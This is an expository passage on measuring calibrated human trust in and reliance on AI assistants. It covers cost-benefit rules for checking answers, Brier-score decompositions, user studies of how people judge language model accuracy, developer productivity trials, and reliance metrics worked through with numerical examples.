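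People can treat yes-or-no judgments in a similar way if the aid shows how strong its evidence is. The most efficient of Bartlett and McCarley's seven models is a weighted average of the person's evidence and the aid's. But in their experiments, people did about equally well whether the aid showed the strength of its evidence or only its yes-or-no answer.

### When a check is worth its cost

Users can also follow an answer but check it first. If the answer is wrong with probability e and an error would cost L, the expected loss without a check is eL. A check that costs k and catches a fraction c of errors prevents cеL of that loss on average, so it is worth making when

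c × e × L > k

Suppose an error costs $100 and a perfect check costs $8 in time. At 95% accuracy, the check would prevent an average loss of $5, which is less than it costs, so the user should skip it. At 60%, it would prevent an average loss of $40, so the user should check. Checking breaks even at 92% accuracy, or at 84% if the check catches only half of all errors.

When several kinds of check are available, a more thorough one is worth using only if it saves more than it adds in cost. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) states this rule for chains of AI agents, comparing the extra cost of a more thorough check with the extra errors it catches. Suppose a quick look costs $2 and catches half of the errors. On a routine answer it saves $2.50, so it is worth doing, but the perfect check would cost another $6 and save only another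 $2.50. On an unusual answer, the perfect check is worth the extra $6 because it saves another $20.

The amount of checking can also vary continuously. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, assume that each further bit of effort catches fewer errors than the last, because people find the obvious ones first. One curve they use has a catch rate of 1 − e^(−t/5) if t is in minutes and five minutes of checking catch 63% of errors (here e is the mathematical constant). At $1 a minute and a loss of $100, the user should stop when another minute would save less than $1:

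| Assistant's accuracy | Best time to spend checking |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 minutes |
| 90% | 3.5 minutes |
| 80% | 6.9 minutes |
| 60% | 10.4 minutes |

Taddeo's equation lacks a rule of this sort. Under this rule, the time rises with the error rate but not in proportion to it, since each doubling of the error rate adds the same three and a half minutes.

Very unreliable answers may not be worth checking, because the user can discard them. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that when a quick score is available for each answer, the best policy has two thresholds. The user accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, discards those below the lower one, and thoroughly checks the rest. In the example with the $8 check, if discarding a right answer costs $40, the user should discard answers that are less than 20% likely to be right and check those between 20% and 92%. Heavy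 checking is therefore not a reliable sign of distrust, since a user who follows this policy doesn't check the answers they trust least.

A user with limited time can't make every worthwhile check. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when checks cost the same, the best policy is to start with the cases where a check reduces error most, and to choose at random only within the last group, when there isn't time to check all of it. With time for 50 perfect checks on the hundred questions, the user should check all 40 unusual answers and 10 of the routine ones. This would catch 16.5 errors on average, compared with 9.5 if the checks were spread at random over all hundred.

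### Delegating to agents

An agent acts on a user's behalf, so the user also has to decide how much of a task to hand over. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker chooses what share of the work to delegate and how hard to check it, and redoes anything they find wrong. The worker does best by delegating everything or nothing, because if delegating one expense claim leaves them better off, so does delegating the next identical one. Partial delegation becomes best only when each further piece is harder to delegate than the one before, perhaps because the worker starts to lose track. Real jobs usually mix different kinds of work, so someone might sensibly delegate all of the routine claims and none of the unusual ones.

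Errors also accumulate when an agent works through a task in steps. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of success and any failure spoils the result, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. If a failed task loses $100 and each check costs $8, a perfect check of the finished work would prevent an average loss of about $40. Checking after every step would cost $80, about twice that loss.

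But one check at the end is enough only if the user can still undo the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent that is right 95% of the time is clearing out old files. If it moves them to a folder, and restoring a file takes $10 worth of the user's effort, mistakes cost an average of 50 cents per decision, so an $8 check isn't worth making. If it deletes them permanently and a wrong deletion costs $1,000, the same check prevents an average loss of $50. The check would still be worth making if the agent were right 99% of the time.

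The check also has to come before the deletion. The catch rate in the rule includes only errors caught in time to prevent the loss, so checking after an irreversible action has a catch rate of zero, however many mistakes the user notices. It therefore makes sense to let an agent sort and draft freely but require approval before it deletes files, sends messages or pays bills, even if it is equally trustworthy at all of these tasks.

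### How people decide

John Lee and Neville Moray found in 1994 that operators weigh their trust in automation against their confidence in themselves, which is roughly the comparison the follow rule calls for. Lee and See summarise the finding by saying that operators with high self-confidence and low trust tend to use manual control, while those with low self-confidence are more inclined to use the automatic controller.

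People who compare an automated system's ability with their own can decide badly if they misjudge themselves. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system, although its performance was based on their behaviour and was exactly as good. Someone might know that an assistant gets 95% of routine questions right but believe that they get 97% right themselves, when they really get 70%. They would reject the assistant's answers and do worse. Their trust in the assistant would be calibrated, so more information about it wouldn't help them.

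People say that stakes affect whether they check. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check a chatbot's answers, though respondents didn't check consistently or systematically. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% said they always verified what they were told and 51% said they did so selectively. One participant came close to the checking rule, saying they were more likely to verify an answer if an error would matter more, if they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge, or if it seemed illogical. Others checked only when an answer looked wrong or strange, which is likely to miss errors that sound plausible. All of this is self-reported, and people who say they always verify answers probably do so less often than they think.

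Expertise affects how likely users are to catch an error and how well they can correct it. In the pilot study *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants felt able to verify an AI system's solution to a simple problem, but only 59.1% felt able to verify one to a complex problem. So people may be least able to check where errors are most likely. If a user would catch only 15% of the assistant's errors on unusual questions, a check that costs $8 saves only $6, even though four answers in ten are wrong. The user then has better reason to ask an expert or do without the answer than to rely on their own check.

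Checking takes time that the person could spend on something else. Lee and See report that people who monitored a reliable system alongside several other tasks often missed its failures, while people who only monitored it caught almost all of them. They attribute this partly to excessive trust. They also mention Moray's suggestion that such monitoring may be close to the best possible, because it balances the time taken from other tasks against the chance of a failure. One would need to know both to tell which explanation is right.

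Checking and agreeing are also separate decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong, and let them search the web or open links before deciding. When the display showed how uncertain each step of the system's reasoning was, people checked outside sources less than with no such display, but they didn't agree with the system more often, so measuring agreement alone would not have revealed the change.

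### Why trust and reliance can diverge without error

The same level of trust can justify different reliance when only the stakes differ. For example, a program might be right 98% of the time at both restaurant bookings and tax returns, but a mistake might cost $20 on a booking and $5,000 on a return. An $8 check would save an average of 40 cents per booking and $100 per return, so it makes sense to check only the return.

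The person who decides whether to check may also bear only part of the loss. Suppose an error costs a firm $100 but costs the employee who missed it only $15. At 60% accuracy, a check saves the firm an average of $40 and the employee $6. If the check costs $8, the employee will skip it even if they know the exact error rate. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation. They show that it can make a worker less valuable to an employer than before AI arrived, even when the worker is unbiased and makes no misjudgment.

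Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit their model to data using one clinician's chest X-ray readings. Working alone, the clinician got 17 of 38 cases entirely right and the AI system got 14. With the system's help, the clinician got 15 right and spent about a third less time per case. The differences are far too small to prove anything, and Huang and colleagues don't offer them as a test. But a clinician paid by the case might accept a few more errors in return for faster readings when the hospital would not.

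People may also rely on a system less than their trust in it would suggest because of how reliance looks to others. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would be invited back at double pay. Workers who knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases and were 79.1% accurate. Those who knew the evaluator would also see how often they switched did so in 26.2% of cases and were 76.4% accurate. Both groups used the same AI, so a difference in trust is unlikely to explain these results.

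The workers had some reason to be cautious, even though they knew evaluators had been told to consider only expected accuracy. Almog later had returning workers rate one another, with their pay depending on the accuracy of the worker they were paired with. These raters marked workers down slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's advice than for one wrong answer.

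## Measuring calibration from what users believe

Freelancers who all had the same AI followed its advice less often when an evaluator could see them do it. Behaviour alone therefore may not show what people expect of a system. Researchers can ask them instead, but the answers can show whether trust is calibrated only if researchers can compare them with the system's performance, and most trust questionnaires don't allow that.

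### Trust questionnaires

A trust questionnaire typically asks people how much they agree with statements about a system, such as "the system is dependable", and researchers average the answers. Of the 96 studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, 16 used a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Others used one of about a dozen different scales or a single question written for the study, which makes their results hard to compare.

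Suppose a user's average answer is 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the assistant is right 81% of the time. We can't say whether the 5 is too high or too low, because someone who mostly agrees that a system is dependable hasn't named a success rate. Converting the 5 to a percentage doesn't help. Dividing it by 7 gives 71%, while treating 1 as 0% and 7 as 100% gives 67%, and the user may not expect either success rate.

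*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* illustrates the problem. 418 people in the UK judged 15 predictions by an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs, then filled in a 30-item questionnaire. Their average answer was 3.89 out of 5. The researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, which gave an average of 0.73, and compared them with six measures of the system's performance. In four of the five experimental groups, the scores did not differ significantly from the system's recall, the share of melanomas it caught. But dividing 3.89 by 5 would have given 0.78, which might have matched a different measure. The researchers themselves suspect that the match with recall was due to chance.

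Questionnaires are more useful for finding out whether trust rises and falls with reliability. The studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed most often compared people's average trust in a more reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one. One experiment, for example, used systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Wischnewski and colleagues object that people may trust the better system more and still overrate both. Also, in 49 of the papers each participant experienced only one condition, so those studies can compare groups but can't show how any one person's trust would have changed.

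Other studies calculate the correlation between trust and reliability, a method the reviewers prefer. But a correlation doesn't measure how much trust changes. Suppose one user rates the four systems 5.7, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.0 out of 7, and another rates them 1, 3, 5 and 7. Both sets correlate perfectly with accuracy, though the first user hardly distinguishes between the systems. Measuring how steeply trust rises would separate the two users, but it wouldn't show which is better calibrated, because nobody knows how many points trust should rise when accuracy rises by ten percentage points. Merritt and colleagues, who measured people's sensitivity to reliability, acknowledged that very sensitive people might be overreacting.

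Many questionnaires also cover more than expected performance, including how well people understand a system and what they think its makers intended. In one of the reviewed studies, a robot's attempts to repair trust after an error made people see it as more benevolent and honest, but not more capable. A total score could therefore rise even if people expected the same performance as before. Views about a maker's intentions matter for judging whether an assistant serves its user, but few researchers analyse the parts of a questionnaire separately.

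General questions may also miss what people have just experienced. Each participant in the skin cancer study saw one of five sets of predictions, which differed in quality. The set they saw explained only 0.2% of the variation in questionnaire scores, compared with 6.4% of the variation in their trust ratings for single predictions and 6.8% of the variation in their estimates of accuracy. The weak effect on questionnaire scores is partly because nobody told the participants which predictions were right. But they had the same information when they rated single predictions, and the set they saw affected those ratings more.

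### Asking for a probability

Researchers can avoid the problem of units by asking users how likely the system is to be right. This measures trust only as an expectation about a task, but people may not mean much more than that by trust when they judge a single output. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy for the same predictions had correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Using sliders from 0 to 100 for all three ratings may have raised these correlations.

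Users' estimates of whether an answer is right can depend on whether researchers ask before or after showing it to them. Before users see the answer, they can only estimate how good the assistant is at questions of that kind, but afterwards they can also use their own knowledge. A geographer who reads that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the answer no chance of being right, however much they trust the assistant in general.

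### The Brier score

One probability can't be checked against one answer, since an answer that was 90% likely to be right may still be wrong. Researchers therefore score many estimates together. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

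Brier score = average of (f − o)²

A lower Brier score is better: a perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Users also have no reason to exaggerate. If they believe an answer has probability p of being right and state f, their expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p.

In the hundred-question example, user A expected 81% accuracy on every question. Each of the 81 right answers adds 0.19², or 0.0361, and each of the 19 wrong ones adds 0.81², or 0.6561, so the average is 0.1539. User B expected 95% on routine questions and 60% on unusual ones, and the same calculation gives 0.1245.

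To see where the difference comes from, we can group the answers by the probability the user stated and split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its success rate. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate. Both averages are weighted by group size. Base uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the overall success rate, which here gives 0.81 × 0.19, or 0.1539. The table adds user C, who underestimates the success rate on both kinds of question, and user D, who expects more success on the kind with the lower success rate.

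| User | Expects on routine | Expects on unusual | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 81% | 0 | 0 | 0.1539 |
| B | 95% | 60% | 0 | 0.0294 | 0.1245 |
| C | 85% | 50% | 0.0100 | 0.0294 | 0.1345 |
| D | 60% | 95% | 0.1225 | 0.0294 | 0.2470 |

A and B have no calibration error, so B's advantage of 0.0294 comes entirely from better resolution. C also scores better than A, even though C's expectations are 10 points too low on both kinds of question. A researcher who looked only at calibration error would rank A above C.

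D's resolution is as high as B's because this part of the score depends only on whether different stated probabilities go with different success rates. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how much trust changes when capability changes. Someone who said 61% for routine questions and 60% for unusual ones would have poor resolution in Lee and See's sense, but would get the same 0.0294 here as B and D.

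A's calibration error of zero depends on the grouping too. If we group the answers by type of question, A is 14 points too low on one type and 21 too high on the other, so its calibration error is 0.0294. The resolution is then also 0.0294, so the total doesn't change. Grouping by type is more informative when the researcher knows which types matter, because it reveals the errors that cancel in A's overall expectation.

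Base uncertainty does not depend on the user. With 20 routine questions and 80 unusual ones, B would score 0.2015, worse than A's score on the original mix, even though B's expectations would still be exactly right. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between users who judged the same set of answers.

Small samples add further error. If B judged only 40 questions, 24 routine and 16 unusual, chance would move the observed success rates away from 95% and 60%. This alone would give B an average calibration error of 0.0072, about a quarter of B's resolution.

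### What people think language models know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were right. Each participant saw the model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the models' confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers and did not show to participants.

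The study used two separate measures instead of the Brier score. Expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between stated confidence and accuracy in groups of answers with similar confidence. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Users A and B both have an expected calibration error of zero, but A's AUC is 0.5 and B's is 0.77 when ties count as half.

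With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' calibration error was much larger than the models' own, mainly because participants thought the models more accurate than they were. For GPT-3.5 it was about 0.29, or 29 percentage points. They were also only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | Model's AUC | Participants' AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
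| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The choice of questions probably accounts for some of the overestimation. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. A participant with a realistic idea of how well a chatbot does on ordinary questions would therefore have overestimated the models' accuracy on these. The choice of questions can't explain the difference in AUC, however, because the models' confidence did distinguish right from wrong answers on the same questions.

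The researchers also had too few estimates per person to calculate individual calibration errors, so they pooled everyone's estimates. One person's overestimates could then cancel another's underestimates, so individual errors may have been larger than the pooled error. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better calibrated than the rest.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations for 179 of the participants. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence took about 9. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Longer explanations of this kind make calibration worse for people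 who already expect too much of the model.

The explanations also varied in how sure they sounded, and participants gave lower estimates when the model said it was not sure. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Participants' calibration and discrimination both improved in this selection. This only simulated an assistant whose wording always matches its confidence, since no participant had used one. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because most knew too little to correct the model.

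Even users who adopted a model's confidence exactly would make many mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks for one method of estimating confidence. In the paper's example, a model with well-calibrated confidence is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

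Steyvers and colleagues tested models that are old by late-2026 standards, so the 29-point gap may not hold for current assistants. If people expected a newer model to be right 80% of the time and it was right 95% of the time, they would be undertrusting it.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

People can also misjudge how much a system helps them, whatever they think of its accuracy. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The trial compared what software developers believed about AI tools with the time their work took. The 16 developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

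The developers forecast that AI would cut task time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, these figures correspond to a forecast of 76 minutes, a later estimate of 80 and a measured time of 119.

Yet the developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the time taken at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. But they were wrong about whether AI would speed up or slow down their work. Economists and machine learning experts were even further off, predicting reductions in completion time of 39% and 38%.

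Using the tools hardly changed the developers' view, perhaps because nobody did the same task twice. Developers could only guess how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. Some also said working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

The trial doesn't show that the developers overtrusted the AI's code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. A developer can judge every suggestion correctly and still lose time by asking for so many. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from experienced developers on large, mature projects.

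In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Developers' belief that AI saved them time was wrong in early 2025 but may therefore have been closer to the truth a year later.

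The developers may also have had some idea of where AI would help. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The data were too weak to establish the overall saving, and the difference between the two figures is even less certain.

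### Surveys of users and of the public

Surveys collect beliefs from many more people but usually don't check them against measurements. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR looked closely at seven people who had estimated a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. It could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

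METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to overcorrect, and the survey alone can't show which. According to METR, the 2025 trial is the only study to have compared survey answers with experimental measurements of the same quantity in the same people.

Staff at the AI developer Anthropic have given much higher figures. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a news report on METR's review of the company, says that in informal polls in October 2026 employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't speed up the whole company to the same degree. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models nearly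 twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them should not be read as overconfidence.

Surveys that ask the public whether they trust AI have less to compare the answers with, because "AI" covers many different uses. If 60% of adults in one country say they trust it and 30% in another do, people in the first country might be thinking of translation and people in the second of medical advice, and both levels of trust could be warranted. Some people may also say no because they dislike the companies involved or fear for their jobs, even though they expect accurate answers from the assistant they use every day.

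A newer survey doesn't solve this, because if the share of people who trust AI rises from 40% to 50% in a year when AI systems also improve, trust may have risen too much, too little or by the right amount. Even a survey that asked for percentages could mislead if it reported only the average. If half the respondents expected an assistant to be right every time and the other half expected 62%, the average would be 81%, which matches the accuracy of the assistant in the example even though every respondent was off by 19 percentage points.

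To find overtrust or undertrust, researchers would have to ask people how many answers in a hundred they expect a particular system to get right on a particular kind of task, then test the same version of the system on tasks of that kind. If most people expected 80 correct answers about train times and the assistant gave 95, they would be undertrusting it on that subject, whatever they had said about AI in general.

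## Measuring calibration from what users do

Someone may correctly expect an assistant to get 95% of train times right and still look up every train. What people say about their reliance is also only a rough guide to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared what participants said about relying on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.43, so their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour.

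Researchers therefore also watch people use these systems. To judge whether someone relied on a system's advice appropriately, they need to know whether the advice was right and what the person would have done without it.

### Answering before and after the advice

The standard experiment comes from research on how people take advice from each other. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI system's advice and then answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews and could change each verdict after seeing the system's. They earned 12 cents for every correct decision on top of a fixed payment.

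Without a participant's initial answer, researchers can't tell advice that changed the person's mind from advice that confirmed what they already thought. If a participant thinks a review is fake and the system agrees, the final verdict shows nothing about reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes these cases, as do Schemmer and colleagues, which leaves the cases in which the person and the system disagree.

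Schemmer and colleagues calculate two rates from the disagreements. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice when they were wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

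People over-rely on a system when they switch from a right answer to follow wrong advice, and under-rely when they keep a wrong answer despite right advice. Many studies also report two rates calculated without regard to whether the advice was right: the agreement rate, which is the share of all final answers that match the system's, and the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer.

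### Two users with 82 right answers

In the hundred-question example, the assistant is right 81 times and the user alone 72 times. Suppose both are right on 58 questions, only the assistant is right on 23, only the user is right on 14, and both give the same wrong answer on 5. Users E and F give the same initial answers, but E adopts most of the assistant's advice and F adopts little of it.

| Before the advice | Questions | E finally right | F finally right |
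|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the assistant right | 23 | 20 | 10 |
| Only the user right | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 82 | 82 |

Both users end with 82 right answers, but every measure of reliance separates them:

| Measure | User E | User F |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 93 of 100 (0.93) | 73 of 100 (0.73) |
| Switch rate | 30 of 37 (0.81) | 10 of 37 (0.27) |
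| Relative AI reliance | 20 of 23 (0.87) | 10 of 23 (0.43) |
| Relative self-reliance | 4 of 14 (0.29) | 14 of 14 (1) |

E gave up ten right answers for wrong ones. F gave up none but turned down thirteen good corrections. Schemmer and colleagues point out an ethical difference between a mistake someone makes because of a system's advice and one they would have made anyway. If these were diagnoses, ten of E's patients would have been better off had E never seen the advice.

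The two users would also fare differently if the assistant changed. Suppose an update made it worse, so that the assistant alone was right on 14 questions and the user alone on 23. If both users kept their habits, E would get about 77 right and F about 87. If the assistant improved instead, E would do better than F. A researcher who recorded only their scores of 82 could not have predicted either result.

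Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would get 95, missing only the five questions on which both were wrong. E and F each get 82. Schemmer and colleagues propose that reliance is appropriate if the person and the system together outperform each of them alone. E and F still pass this test by one answer, since the assistant alone gets 81. Schemmer and colleagues treat perfect scores on both rates as a theoretical goal, because some errors are random and give no sign that anything is wrong.

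Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show how accuracy can mislead people who compare designs. In their hypothetical case, a system is right 70% of the time, and people accept half of its advice without being able to tell good from bad, so half of their decisions are right. With one new design, they accept only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With another, they accept 90%, including all the wrong advice. Both designs raise accuracy to 60%, so accuracy alone doesn't show that people reject all the wrong advice with the first design and none of it with the second.

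*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off in an experiment with real participants. People who saw explanations that included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people whose explanations only pointed to features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation.

### What the hotel review experiment found

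Participants in the hotel review experiment resembled F more than E. Among those who saw only the system's verdict, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. A second group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the system. Their relative AI reliance was 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while their relative self-reliance was about the same at 69%. Average self-reported trust hardly differed between the groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

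Schemmer and colleagues call the 30% severe under-reliance. Whether that is fair depends on how accurate the system was, which is hard to judge from this experiment. The system was correct on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was correct on exactly half, to get enough cases of wrong advice. Participants in the first group were right 55.5% of the time on their own, so they were slightly more likely than the system to be right when the two disagreed, and ignoring the advice altogether would have worked slightly better in this experiment than always taking it.

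With an ordinary mix of reviews, participants who switched at the same rates would have been right about 65% of the time, assuming their errors were independent of the system's, compared with 86% if they had always followed the system. Participants received no specific information about the system's accuracy and no feedback after two practice reviews, so they had little way of knowing whether to treat it as 50% or 86% accurate.

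Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are useful because one can apply them to a different mix of cases, as in this calculation. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if the system made fewer mistakes, but people who got feedback probably wouldn't.

### Names for the same behaviour

Muhammad Raees and Konstantinos Papangelis, in their 2026 review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, sort the research into three views. The traditional view looks only at the advice and the final answer. Schemmer and colleagues introduced what the review calls the appropriateness view, which adds the initial answer but counts only disagreements. The dominance view, from Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, includes every combination. The review gives these names to the eight possible patterns:

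| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
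| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Cabitza and colleagues use "dominance" to mean the influence a system can exert on people's judgment and decisions. They distinguish its harmful side, automation bias, from its helpful side, algorithm appreciation, and apply their methods to four medical case studies. This suits hospitals, which want to know whether a system changes doctors' minds for better or worse. Some of the terms are confusing at first. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means adopting a correct answer after giving a wrong one, which most people would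 call taking good advice.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, develops measures of influence that go beyond agreement. It reports that AI had the most influence on decisions about X-rays, while people making decisions about MRI scans showed a strong tendency to keep their initial judgment. Agreement scores missed differences of this kind, as one would expect, since a doctor who changed her mind because of the system gets the same score as one who agreed with it from the start.

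The term "over-reliance" is especially confusing because researchers divide by different totals, so rates from different studies can be compared only after checking the denominators. User E gave up 10 right answers for wrong advice. Dividing by the 14 questions on which this could happen gives 71%. The review's formula divides by all 37 disagreements, which gives 27%. The traditional view also counts the five questions on which E and the assistant were both wrong, so E accepted 15 of 19 pieces of wrong advice, or 79%. By that measure, even F, who never gave up a right answer, over-relied 26% of the time.

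A combined score can also rise when people get no better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). A score that counts right advice accepted and wrong advice rejected rises whenever people accept more advice, if most of the advice is right.

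### Relying too much and relying on the wrong cases

E and F could have reached 95 right answers only if they could always tell who was right. Guo and colleagues judge users against an ideally rational person who knows only the question, the user's initial answer, the AI's advice and how often the user and the AI tend to be right in such cases. They call this person's expected score the rational benchmark, and compare it with a rational baseline, the score from always following either the user or the AI, whichever is better overall. In the example, the baseline is 81, from always following the assistant.

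Guo and colleagues define a user's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which they follow the AI, which is the same quantity as the switch rate. A user relies too much if this share is above the rational person's level and too little if it is below. But the level alone doesn't show how much relying too much or too little worsens the user's results. If the AI and the user were both guessing, every level of reliance would give the same poor result.

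They therefore measure mistakes by the score people lose, and split the loss into two parts. They imagine a rational person who must follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the user, but can choose which ones. The reliance loss is the difference between the benchmark and this person's score, and comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the difference between this person's score and the user's, and comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

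If each question contained enough clues to reveal who was right, the rational person would follow the assistant in 23 of the 37 disagreements and answer 95 questions correctly.

| | User E | User F |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the user follows the assistant | 30 | 10 |
| Rational benchmark | 95 | 95 |
| Best score possible with that many | 88 | 82 |
| User's score | 82 | 82 |
| Reliance loss | 7 | 13 |
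| Discrimination loss | 6 | 0 |

F chose the ten switches perfectly and simply needed to make more of them. E would have to follow the assistant less often and also choose better. (Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 14, so that they can compare experiments that use different scales.)

The split between reliance loss and discrimination loss depends on what one assumes users could have known. Suppose 19 of the disagreements are on routine questions, where the assistant is right in 17, and 18 are on unusual ones, where it is right in 6. If the type of question is the only clue, a rational person follows the assistant only on routine questions and scores 87. E's reliance loss is then 3.7 and the discrimination loss is 1.3. But F's score of 82 is higher than the 79.9 that a rational person who made only ten switches would expect.

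In theory nobody can beat a benchmark that includes everything they know, so F must have noticed something besides the type of question or been lucky. Luck is quite possible, since a user who switched answers in ten of the routine disagreements at random would do as well as F about one time in five.

Researchers face the same problem with real data, where each case may be unique. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating a high and a low estimate of the benchmark. For the high estimate, they assume that a rational person could have foreseen the outcome of each case. For the low one, they group similar cases and assume that the person knows only how often the AI and the user are right in each group.

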